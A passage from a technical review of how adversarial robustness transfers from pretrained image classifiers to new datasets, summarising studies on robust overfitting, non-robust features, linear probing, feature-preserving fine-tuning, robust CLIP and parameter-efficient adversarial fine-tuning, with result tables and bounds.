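| Hendrycks and colleagues' baseline | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 | 57.4 | 11.6 |
| Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network | AutoAttack | 53.4 | 54.9 | 1.5 |
| Best checkpoints | AutoAttack | 52.6 | 54.9 | 2.3 |
| Best checkpoints, with weight perturbation | AutoAttack | 54.0 | 57.4 | 3.4 |

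On this evidence, about 1.5 to 3.5 points of the original 11.6-point gain remain. The true gain may be a little higher, because the randomly initialised networks in the last three rows are larger than the pretrained ones. Clean accuracy also no longer stays level, and is 1.8 points higher with pretraining in the comparison of best checkpoints without weight perturbation.

The estimate for CIFAR-100 is rougher. Early stopping raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy there by 6.7 points, from 21.4% to 28.1%. If it did as much for the Wide ResNet, the baseline would rise from 24.3% to 31.0%, and pretraining would add 2.5 points. Under AutoAttack, the pretrained network scores 28.4% and a network from Rice and colleagues scores 19.0%, but the latter is probably an overfitted checkpoint, because its clean accuracy is closer to that at the end of their training run than to that at the best epoch.

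The last-layer result needs the same correction, because its 46.6% beats the original baseline but is about ten points below an early-stopped network. The result is still good evidence that robust features transfer, but it gives little support to the idea that tuning the last layer is enough.

Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies for overfitting, and only one clearly improved on early stopping. They added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images, with labels predicted by a classifier trained on clean images, and the ResNet-18's best score rose to 59.8%. Pretraining also adds images, but it helped less in this case. The same Wide ResNet 28-10 reached 59.5% AutoAttack accuracy when such pictures were added directly to the target training, and 54.9% after ImageNet pretraining. CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, so these extra pictures were unusually well suited to it.

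### Robust and non-robust features

The surviving gain, and the last-layer result especially, imply that a robust network has learned something that applies beyond its own dataset. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an account of what that is. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define:

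- a useful feature, for which E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the correct label;
- a robustly useful feature, for which E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that it still does so under the worst permitted attack;
- a useful but non-robust feature, which correlates with the label on clean images but which an attacker can turn against it.

Suppose the shape of an animal's ears correlates with the label at 0.6, falling to 0.4 under attack, while a faint texture correlates at 0.8, falling to −0.5. Clean training favours the texture because it predicts the label better without an attack, while adversarial training favours the ears because they still predict it under attack. On this account, an ordinary network is vulnerable because it has learned real but fragile patterns in the data.

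Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets. They took each CIFAR-10 image x, started from an unrelated image, and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last-layer features matched those of x. They gave the new image the label of x. Any feature that the robust network ignored came from the unrelated image and so carried no information about the label. Clean training on this set produced a network with considerable robustness on the normal test images. A second set, made by matching the features of a cleanly trained network, produced a network with almost none. The same pattern appeared when the new network had a different architecture, so the robustness must have passed through the features rather than through particular weights.

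The other training sets contained only non-robust clues. Ilyas and colleagues altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the labels look wrong, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Networks trained on these images still classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the new labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing. They reached 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, so that the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer.

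This account fits most of the transfer results. A frozen robust backbone passes on features that hold up under attack, so a new head inherits some robustness. Retraining every layer on clean data brings back non-robust features because they lower the clean loss, and pgd→nat with all layers retrained ended at 0.0% in the CIFAR comparison. Long adversarial training of every layer should remove non-robust features whatever the starting point, so a robust start should give only a small advantage.

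If a cleanly trained network holds both robust and non-robust features, adversarially training a new head should pick out the robust ones, yet nat→pgd with only the last layer retrained also scored 0.0%. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can easily alter. This would explain the result, because a head can only reweight finished features and so couldn't separate the two. Changes to earlier layers could separate them, which would fit Walter and colleagues' partial success in retraining only the batch normalisation layers.

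Later work has challenged this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really features, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit non-robust features from those that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that the second kind exists.

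Whether a vulnerability comes from non-robust features in the data or a bug in the weights could matter for transfer. Any network can learn the target data's non-robust features during target training, whatever its starting weights. But a developer who copies the source weights also copies any bug in them, and the bug would presumably remain as long as the backbone is frozen. Adversarial training on the target would then have to repair the weights as well as determine which features the network uses.

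Theory supports the idea that the source training has to be adversarial. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that receive labelled examples of a new task in their input and classify without changing their weights. They reach the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve on the new task if their pretraining is adversarial, but not if it is ordinary, even with unlimited pretraining tasks and examples. Because no weights change, this is the extreme case of limited target training, and the result doesn't carry over to full adversarial fine-tuning.

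### Adversarial pretraining without labels

ImageNet pretraining introduces attacks and new images together. *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of the attacks, because its main experiments used the CIFAR-10 training images for both pretraining and fine-tuning. The pretraining was self-supervised, so the network solved puzzles made from the images instead of learning from class labels. In Selfie it chose the right patch to fill a gap, in Rotation it identified how far an image had been turned, and in Jigsaw it identified how an image's pieces had been rearranged.

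Chen and colleagues copied the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 from each pretrained network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and fine-tuned for up to 100 epochs. The table shows percentage accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, all layers | 47.22 | 47.22 | 47.22 |
| Clean | Adversarial, all layers | 50.42 | 50.95 | 50.94 |
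| Adversarial | Adversarial, all layers | 51.05 | 50.40 | 49.61 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, copied blocks frozen | 37.65 | 45.10 | 32.59 |
| Adversarial | Clean, copied blocks frozen | 6.30 | 18.22 | 2.68 |
| Adversarial | Clean, all layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The headline gain is 3.83 points, from 47.22% to 51.05% with Selfie. Clean pretraining accounts for 3.20 of those points, and making the pretraining adversarial adds the remaining 0.63. With the other two pretraining tasks, adversarial pretraining did worse than clean pretraining, by 0.55 points for Rotation and 1.33 for Jigsaw. The standard error of such a difference is about 0.7 points, so these results show no benefit from adversarial over clean pretraining when all layers are then adversarially fine-tuned for a long time.

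Chen and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to adversarial fine-tuning, which is clearly right, and credit robust pretraining mainly with speeding up that fine-tuning. The second claim is harder to accept because clean pretraining speeds it up nearly as much. The checkpoints they selected came from epochs 46 to 50 after adversarial pretraining, epochs 45 to 60 after clean pretraining, and epoch 99 without pretraining.

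Robust overfitting may also have inflated the gain of about three points from pretraining in general. Chen and colleagues selected the checkpoints for these results by clean accuracy, which can keep rising while robust accuracy falls. The baseline's checkpoint came from almost the end of training, long after the learning rate drops at epochs 30 and 50, whereas the pretrained networks' checkpoints came from around the second drop.

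Robust features partly survived when the copied blocks were frozen. With Rotation pretraining, freezing these blocks and adversarially training the remaining layers gave 45.10% robust accuracy, not far below full adversarial training from random weights. There is no matching result for frozen blocks from clean pretraining, the comparison in which robust pretraining should help most. Increasing the number of pretraining images from 30,000 to 150,000 raised robust accuracy by about one percentage point when all layers were trained and hardly at all when the copied blocks were frozen. Averaging the predictions of the three fine-tuned networks raised it more, to 54.64%, but took three times the computation.

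*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives a stronger reason to think that the choice of training task matters. It studies CLIP, a model that learned to match web images with their captions and can therefore classify new datasets by matching pictures to class names. The standard way to make CLIP robust is to train it against attacks on a labelled dataset. Training it instead on attacked web images and their captions, as in its original task, gave higher average robust accuracy across many datasets, 35.6%, or 38.4% with added terms that regularise how the model responds to attacked images. The attack budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR. CLIP was also not trained on the individual target datasets, so its features were used unchanged, whereas Chen and colleagues' networks had up to 100 epochs to change theirs.

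### Better transfer on clean images

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found that robust weights are a good starting point for clean accuracy on a new dataset, even though adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on the dataset it uses. They transferred clean and robust ImageNet networks to 12 image datasets, using clean training on each target. In the adversarial training on ImageNet, they limited the overall size of the perturbation (‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε) rather than the change to each pixel.

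With a frozen backbone and a new linear head, the best robust network beat the best ordinary one on 11 of the 12 datasets, by an average of 5.1 points across all 12. Over half of the total gain came from CIFAR-10 (14.2 points) and CIFAR-100 (20.9 points). With every layer fine-tuned, the robust network won on 10 datasets, but the average gain shrank to 0.8 points. For clean accuracy, as for robust accuracy, initialisation therefore matters much more when training on the target dataset can change less of the network. The comparison somewhat favours the robust networks, because Salman and colleagues took the best result over several values of ε, which gave those networks more chances to do well.

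Robustness and source accuracy seem to contribute separately to transfer accuracy. Salman and colleagues trained six architectures with ε fixed at 3 and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better to CIFAR-10. The best of them scored 66.1% on ImageNet, 11 points below the best ordinary network, but reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10 after transfer, against 97.8% for the ordinary network. As width increased, transfer accuracy kept rising for robust networks but levelled off or fell for ordinary ones.

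Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, independently reached the same conclusion from 14,400 fine-tuned networks. The robust networks' advantage was largest when the target dataset had few training images, and these networks also learned faster. Utrera and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely on shapes more than textures, and that shapes carry over better between datasets. Their robust network scored 20.1% on ImageNet images with altered textures, compared with 11.4% for the non-robust network. But Salman and colleagues also tested networks trained on such images to ignore texture, and these transferred less well than robust networks on every dataset, so a preference for shape can't be the whole explanation.

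The best source budget is also unsettled. Salman and colleagues found that an ε of 1 to 3 worked best for the CIFAR datasets, and a value about ten times smaller for most others. They suspected that image resolution was the reason, because enlarging a small CIFAR image to ImageNet size spreads each original pixel over many, which makes the differences between classes too large for a small change to hide. When they shrank all the datasets to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again, the others began to behave like CIFAR. Utrera and colleagues, who limited the change to each pixel in this comparison, found instead that the best source budget was smaller for CIFAR than for their other targets.

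Robustness alone does not guarantee better clean accuracy. In the 2026 analysis of linear transformers, adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy on new tasks even with unlimited data. When clean accuracy does rise, robust accuracy is harder to interpret, and researchers disagree about how much of a robust initialisation's advantage under attack comes from better clean accuracy.

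## Ordinary fine-tuning from a robust start

Clean training on the target adds almost no robustness of its own, so it is the simplest test of inherited robustness. Wünsch found that clean retraining of a robust source network was roughly 10 to 250 times faster than adversarial training from scratch.

### How clean training erases robustness

In the CIFAR comparison, pgd→nat kept about 12% robust accuracy when the early layers stayed frozen and none when every layer was trained. To examine where robustness is lost, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, divided adversarially trained Wide ResNets into 17 blocks, gave the last few blocks new random weights, and trained only those blocks on clean images from the same dataset. When only the final blocks were retrained, the CIFAR-10 network scored about 46% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, matching its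 original 45.84%. As more blocks were retrained, robust accuracy dropped suddenly and ended near zero.

The retrained blocks started from random weights, so they had no robustness to lose. But starting with robust weights in every layer doesn't help either. When Shafahi and colleagues moved a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 and trained the whole backbone on clean images with almost no constraint, robust accuracy fell to 0.61% within about 26 epochs.

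Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features predicts this forgetting, because those features lower the clean loss and nothing in clean training penalises them.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, took a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million clean images and fine-tuned it on Caltech256, attacking it every 50 steps early in training with a budget of 1/255. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. The rise is expected, because a model has to recognise an image before it can recognise an attacked version of it. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to non-robust features learned from the target data. The timing is consistent with this, but it remains a hypothesis because they didn't measure the features. Even the limited robustness of a cleanly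 pretrained model can therefore decline during fine-tuning.

### A new head on frozen features

Shafahi and colleagues also froze the whole backbone and trained only a new linear head on clean target images. All accuracies below are percentages, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

| Source → target | Budget | Clean, ordinary backbone | Clean, robust backbone | Robust, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
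| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05 | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66 | 41.59 | 11.63 |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes → the other half | 8/255 | 71.44 | 58.48 | 15.86 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49 | 88.33 | 22.66 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84 | 68.88 | 15.21 |

With an ordinary backbone, robust accuracy never exceeded 0.05%. The robust backbone lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 13 points in transfers between the CIFAR tasks, but by only 2 to 4 points in transfers from ImageNet. Salman and colleagues found that robust ImageNet backbones raised clean accuracy on CIFAR. However, they could choose the best of several source budgets, and they limited the overall size of the perturbation.

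Adversarial training from random weights, with the same architecture and enlarged images, reached 53.11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100 at the same budget of 5/255. The model with the frozen ImageNet backbone reached 43% and 51% of those robust accuracies without training on adversarial target images. Its clean accuracy was 6 and 9 points higher.

Two of Shafahi and colleagues' comparisons are more generous to transfer because they compare tasks with different numbers of classes. They note that the CIFAR-10 model keeps most of the ImageNet network's robust accuracy of roughly 27%. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the network classified only 59.05% of its clean images correctly. About 46% of those images were still classified correctly under attack, compared with 26% on CIFAR-10. They also average the results for two halves of CIFAR-100, one of which the backbone had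 already seen, and conclude that transfer matches adversarial training on all 100 classes, but choosing among the 50 classes in each half is easier than choosing among 100.

Adding hidden layers to the head doesn't help much. On the frozen ImageNet backbone, a linear head fitted 88.84% of CIFAR-100's training images. One hidden layer raised this to 100% but didn't improve clean test accuracy. Robust accuracy under PGD seemed to increase with each extra layer, even on the ordinary backbone, where it rose from zero to 6.61% with five hidden layers. Shafahi and colleagues suspected gradient masking, so they switched to the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, whose loss uses the raw class scores and so doesn't fade when the network is very confident. Under CW, the ordinary backbone's robust accuracy fell back to 0.00%, while the robust backbone kept its robustness.

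This low-compute method does best when target images are scarce. Shafahi and colleagues reduced CIFAR-100 to between 5 and 250 training images per class. With very few images, a head trained on clean images on top of the robust ImageNet backbone had higher clean and robust accuracy than either adversarial fine-tuning or adversarial training from random weights. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave the more robust model, though its clean accuracy stayed lower.

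### Fine-tuning without forgetting

Freezing the backbone protects its robustness but stops it from adapting to the target. Shafahi and colleagues tried a compromise based on learning without forgetting, a method for teaching a network a new task while preserving what it learned from an old one. They let clean training change the backbone but penalised any change in its features:

min over w, θ of L( h_w(g_θ(x)), y ) + λ · ‖ g_θ(x) − g_θ*(x) ‖₂

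The first term is the ordinary loss on the target, where w are the weights of the head and θ are the weights of the backbone. The second term measures how far an image's features have moved from those the source network produces with its original robust weights θ*, which stay fixed. The weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalises this movement.

Shafahi and colleagues first ran every target image through the source network and stored its features. They then trained the head alone for 10,000 steps, and the head and backbone together for another 10,000, leaving the batch normalisation parameters unchanged. They didn't use random crops or flips, because the stored features would no longer have matched the altered images. The results for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 were as follows.

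| λ | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 17.70 | 72.05 |
| 0.1 | 18.62 | 73.39 |
| 0.01 | 17.55 | 77.73 |
| 0.005 | 17.61 | 79.35 |
| 0.0025 | 15.42 | 81.90 |
| 0.001 | 4.70 | 86.15 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.61 | 89.07 |

At λ = 0.005, clean accuracy is 7.3 points higher than with a frozen backbone, and robust accuracy is practically the same. Reducing λ to 0.001 gains another 6.8 points of clean accuracy but loses 12.9 points of robust accuracy. The right value also depends on the task. For transfer between the two halves of CIFAR-100, λ = 0.005 reduced robust accuracy from 15.86% to 10.52%, and 0.01 was the better choice. A developer would therefore have to attack the model on held-out images to choose λ, even though the training needs no attacks.

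The penalty compares features only on clean images, so it is a little surprising that it works. A network could match the source features on every training image and still be vulnerable to small perturbations of those images. Presumably this doesn't happen because training starts from the robust weights and can satisfy the penalty without moving far from them. The penalty preserves inherited robustness without increasing it much. Adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 gave 45.84% robust accuracy and 87.25% clean accuracy.

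Shafahi and colleagues also used the method to improve a robust model on its own dataset. They fine-tuned the robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images with λ = 0.00005. Clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.71%, which they describe as a gain of roughly 2%. Robust accuracy rose from 22.76% to 23.44% under PGD and fell from 23.16% to 22.94% under CW. Both changes in robust accuracy are within sampling error.

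The clean gain is probably real, although it comes from the best of five values of λ. However, the starting network had trained for about 205 epochs, long enough for robust overfitting, so early stopping alone might have improved it.

### A bound for linear heads

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that the features limit how much damage an attack can do to a linear head. Write the classifier as f(x) = W g(x), where W holds one row of weights per class. For n independently drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ:

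L_adv − L_clean ≤ C₁ · w_max · S + C₂ · √( log(2/ρ) / 2n )

S = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖ g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ) ‖₂

- L_adv and L_clean are the expected losses with and without an attack.
- S is the adversarial sensitivity score, the furthest an attack can move an image's features, averaged over the images.
- w_max is the length of the longest row of W. This is the version for cross-entropy, and other losses may need a different measure of W.
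- C₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores, and equals 2 for cross-entropy.
- C₂ is the largest value the loss can take. Its term covers the error from using only n images and shrinks as n grows.

If an attack moves the features by some distance, the head's scores change by at most w_max times that distance, and the loss changes by at most C₁ times the change in the scores. Smaller head weights should therefore limit the rise in loss. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights in a head trained on CIFAR-10, w_max fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46.

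The bound is loose. For the unpenalised head on a robust CIFAR-100 backbone with S = 0.98, the bound without its sampling term allows the loss to rise by 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 ≈ 8.6, about 12 times the measured rise of 0.74.

A second theorem deals with single images. No attack can change the prediction y if it moves the features by no more than

min over j ≠ y of ( f(x)_y − f(x)_j ) / ‖ W_y − W_j ‖₂

which is the lead over each rival class divided by the distance between the two classes' weights. On CIFAR-10, 13.4% of test images met this condition and all of them withstood the attack, but so did many others, since robust accuracy was 42.2%. In practice the condition isn't quite a guarantee, because Nern and colleagues estimated the largest movement with an attack, which may miss the true maximum.

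Both results hold in only one direction. Stable features guarantee that any rise in loss is small, but unstable features don't prove that a classifier is fragile, because its head may be insensitive to the directions in which they move. A low S also doesn't mean that the classifier is good, since a backbone that gave every image the same features would have S = 0 but leave the head no way to tell images apart.

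The theorems hold for any fixed network with a linear final layer, including a fully fine-tuned one. But fine-tuning changes g and therefore S, and the theory gives no way to predict the new S from the old one. Nern and colleagues measured S after fine-tuning for two robust backbones transferred to CIFAR-10.

| Source | Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
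| CIFAR-100 | Head only | 70.9 | 42.2 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | All layers | 94.2 | 3.9 | 8.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Head first, then all layers | 93.9 | 1.4 | 6.44 |
| ImageNet | Head only | 92.4 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | All layers | 98.6 | 38.4 | 12.6 |
| ImageNet | Head first, then all layers | 98.5 | 44.5 | 9.8 |

The CIFAR-100 rows show the usual forgetting. The 42.2% isn't comparable with Shafahi and colleagues' 17.70%, because the backbone came from a newer training method. When the backbone is transferred from ImageNet, the order reverses, and the frozen backbone gives the least robust model. Nern and colleagues suggest this happens because small CIFAR images enlarged to ImageNet size look too unlike the source images. The backbone's S was only 1.27 on ImageNet itself, so its features had lost most of their stability before target training began.

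So freezing protects robustness only if the frozen features are stable on the target images. Full clean fine-tuning doesn't always destroy robustness either. On Intel Image, a set of scene photographs, the ImageNet backbone kept 85% to 86% robust accuracy with all three methods.

Backbones without adversarial training also pass on their vulnerabilities through a linear head. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised backbones and one supervised one. They ranked the models by the share of accuracy each lost under attack, first on ImageNet and then after transfer to other datasets. With linear probing, the two rankings correlated at 0.93 over all attacks (1 would mean identical rankings) and at 0.79 for attacks designed separately for each image. After full fine-tuning, the correlation for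 these image-specific attacks fell to 0.12.

That fits Nern and colleagues' results, though a correlation across eight models is a rough measure, and the fall from 0.79 to 0.12 could be partly chance. But for universal perturbations, where the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image, the correlation was still 0.88 after full fine-tuning, so some weaknesses of a backbone seem to persist after retraining.

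### Paying for adversarial training once

If robust features can serve new tasks, one developer could run adversarial training and everyone else could adapt the model with little compute. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves that this is possible in a simplified setting. The transformer learns each new task in context, from N clean labelled examples given alongside the attacked image.

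Each "image" is a vector x = y · U · a, with a label y of +1 or −1. The vector a follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which are the same for every task. U is a random rotation or reflection, drawn anew for each task. The two classes are therefore mirror-image clouds of points, and tasks differ only in how the clouds are oriented. The attacker may move the query by a total distance of ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The proof also assumes that:

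- μ is not zero, and Σ gives some variation in every direction;
- ε√d is less than the length of μ, so the attacker can't cancel the difference between the classes;
- the transformer has at least r layers, where r counts the distinct variances (eigenvalues of Σ) among the directions that contribute to μ;
- the loss is smooth, decreasing and strictly convex with bounded derivatives, like the logistic loss;
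- attention is linear, and training finds the best weights within a fixed size limit.

After adversarial pretraining on T tasks, the robust error on a new task exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T + 1/N. Clean pretraining can't match this because the optimal rule depends on the attack. If the features vary independently, the rule gives feature i the weight μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ), where λᵢ is its variance and τ is zero without an attack and grows with ε. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a fainter one has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attack the weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies heavily on the fainter feature. With τ = 1 they are 0.5 and about 0.1. The transformer can infer a task's orientation from the examples in its input, but τ depends on the pretraining. The rules with and without an attack coincide only when r = 1.

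Robust adaptation also needs more examples. A clean classifier needs one example to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error, while a robust one needs a number that grows as √d to come within the same margin.

The experiments on real images are less conclusive. Six-layer transformers with standard attention had to distinguish two classes absent from their pretraining data. Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% on Caltech256 and from 27.6% to 52.8% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. But with two equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% under any attack, so the Tiny ImageNet result is barely above that baseline.

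CLIP makes the idea more practical because it needs only the names of the new classes. AdvFLYP, the method of *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder against two-step PGD on a million captioned web images. One of its added loss terms resembles Shafahi and colleagues' penalty and keeps the features of attacked images close to those of the clean images and to those that the original CLIP computes.

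AdvFLYP averaged 38.39% robust accuracy over 14 datasets and three attacks at ε = 1/255, compared with 2.35% for the original CLIP. Clean accuracy fell from 62.03% to 55.84%. Robust accuracy ranged from 78.69% on STL-10, a set of everyday objects, to 3.73% on recognising the country where a photograph was taken, and was 6.34% on identifying types of aircraft.

A budget of 1/255 lets each pixel value change by only one level, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. AdvFLYP's average fell to 21.69% at 2/255 and to 5.93% at 4/255, the lower of the two usual budgets.

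Robust accuracy at 4/255 was also low in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), which used 100-step PGD to test four methods tuned on Tiny ImageNet. The methods averaged between 2.31% and 8.65% on 15 other datasets. Even these figures may be too high, because one of the four, TGA-ZSR, averaged 37.93% under PGD in AdvFLYP's tests at 1/255 but only 0.07% under AutoAttack.

Adversarial pretraining on a much larger scale gives better results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP image encoder against attacks from the start, on about a billion web images. Their model, ΔCLIP, reached 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 on ImageNet without being trained on it. The best earlier robust CLIP in their comparison reached 42.5% robust accuracy, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on ImageNet. ΔCLIP is also a larger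 network and was trained on far more attacked images, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from adversarial training from the start. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary CLIP training, which already takes a lot of computation.

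## Adversarial fine-tuning: which weights to update and how to start the classifier

Fine-tuning a whole network on clean images usually erases the robustness that came with its weights. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the network to resist attacks, so the finished model is robust whether or not the original robustness survives. But it can still damage robust features learned from over a million source images, which the network then has to relearn from a few thousand target images. The damage depends on which weights can change and on the state of the new classifier when training begins.

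The head matters because everything the backbone learns from the loss passes through it. With a linear head W and the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to an image's features is

∂L/∂g = Wᵀ(p − y)

where p is the list of class probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. On a 100-class task, a random head gives each class about 1%, so p − y has a length of nearly 1 for every image. A trained head that gives the correct class 80% cuts this to about 0.2. A random W also turns the error into an arbitrary direction, so the backbone receives large corrections that have little to do with which features suit the new classes. Heads usually start with small weights, which weakens the first updates, so the direction is probably the bigger problem. The training attack suffers too, because PGD spends the early batches attacking a classifier that can't yet tell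 the classes apart.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses this problem without adversarial training. In a simple linear setting, it proves that full fine-tuning from a random head always leaves some error on data unlike the training set, even when the pretrained features were perfect. It proposes training the head alone first, then fine-tuning everything. But a fully trained head isn't always the best start. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) gives an example of transfer from ImageNet to the object dataset STL10, where starting with a partly trained head worked better than starting with a random or fully trained one.

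### Six methods and two starting points

Hua and colleagues tested which weights to update and which to start from on two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. They used an ordinary version of each and a robust version that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against three-step PGD at 4/255. They adapted these models to CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 by full fine-tuning, linear probing and four parameter-efficient methods, training against seven-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives Swin-B's percentage accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

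| Weights updated | CIFAR-10, nat→pgd | CIFAR-10, pgd→nat | CIFAR-10, pgd→pgd | Caltech256, nat→pgd | Caltech256, pgd→nat | Caltech256, pgd→pgd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.79 | 0.92 | 59.12 | 34.77 | 0.16 | 49.13 |
| Adapters | 32.83 | 4.26 | 55.70 | 10.27 | 3.90 | 52.73 |
| LoRA | 47.67 | 13.51 | 56.88 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 50.25 |
| Biases | 35.02 | 7.06 | 56.94 | 1.44 | 0.79 | 52.43 |
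| Visual prompts | 35.12 | 14.62 | 57.38 | 18.36 | 11.50 | 53.07 |
| Head only | 1.62 | 21.91 | 37.30 | 0.60 | 47.10 | 54.47 |

With adversarial training on the target, the robust start did better in all 24 comparisons, which covered two transformers, two datasets and six methods. Its advantage was always smallest for full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it added 7.3 points for Swin-B and only 1.2 for ViT-B. On Caltech256, where Hua and colleagues trained on 14,649 images, it added 14.4 points for Swin-B and 10.8 for ViT-B.

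Linear probing never exceeded 1.62% robust accuracy when the backbone had not been robustly pretrained. Adversarially training only the last block similarly failed on clean CIFAR-100 features. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* supports this with a larger set of backbones, in which the top eight for linear probing were all robustly pretrained.

Some of the nat→pgd scores are low because the model failed to learn anything. With LoRA on Caltech256, the ordinary Swin-B classified 0.29% of clean images correctly, below the 0.39% expected from guessing among 257 classes. A different training schedule might help in such cases, and *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) proposes one that changes the attack budget during training.

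Starting from a robust model worked better than starting from one pretrained on a larger clean dataset. With full adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech256, a ViT-B started from CLIP weights reached 5.29% robust accuracy, compared with 25.91% from ordinary ImageNet weights and 36.68% from robust ones.

### Inherited and acquired robustness

On Caltech256, the most robust Swin-B was the one with the fewest trainable weights. Hua and colleagues explain this by splitting robust accuracy into an inherited part, which is the pgd→nat score, and a part acquired through adversarial training on the target, which is the increase from pgd→nat to pgd→pgd. For linear probing on Caltech256, 47.10 of the 54.47 points are inherited, or 86%. The inherited share is 22% for visual prompts and less than 1% for full fine-tuning.

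The subtraction works well for linear probing because the backbone is identical in both runs. For full fine-tuning, it understates what the source weights contribute, because clean training destroys their robustness but adversarial training need not destroy all of it. Full adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech256 reached 34.77% from ordinary weights and 49.13% from robust ones, so starting from robust weights added 14.4 points. The subtraction gives their contribution as 0.16 points.

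Linear probing did far worse on CIFAR-10, with 37.30% robust accuracy, because the frozen features suited the small, enlarged images less well. Hua and colleagues propose a way to predict this from clean accuracy. Their "transferred accuracy" is the relative difference between linear probing and full fine-tuning when both use clean training:

(clean accuracy of linear probing − clean accuracy of full fine-tuning) / clean accuracy of full fine-tuning

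"Transferred robustness" is the same ratio calculated with robust accuracy after adversarial training. For Swin-B, transferred accuracy and transferred robustness are −3% and +11% on Caltech256, and −8% and −37% on CIFAR-10. Across 51 models and five datasets, the two measures had a correlation of 0.896.

A developer could therefore run two clean training jobs, which take little compute, to judge whether adversarial linear probing is likely to be enough. But there is less evidence for the correlation than there seems to be, because Hua and colleagues paired every linear-probing run with every full fine-tuning run on the same dataset, which turned 11 CIFAR-10 settings into 30 points on their plot. Most of the pattern probably comes from differences between five datasets.

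### Robust Linear Initialisation

Linear probing preserves robust features but can't adapt them, and full fine-tuning can adapt them but starts by disturbing them. Hua and colleagues' method, Robust Linear Initialisation (RoLI), runs one after the other:

1. Load the robust backbone and attach a head with random weights.
2. Freeze the backbone and train the head against PGD on the target images.
3. Keep this head. If the fine-tuning method adds modules, set them to zero so that the network's output doesn't change.
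4. Unfreeze the weights that the method updates, and train against PGD again.

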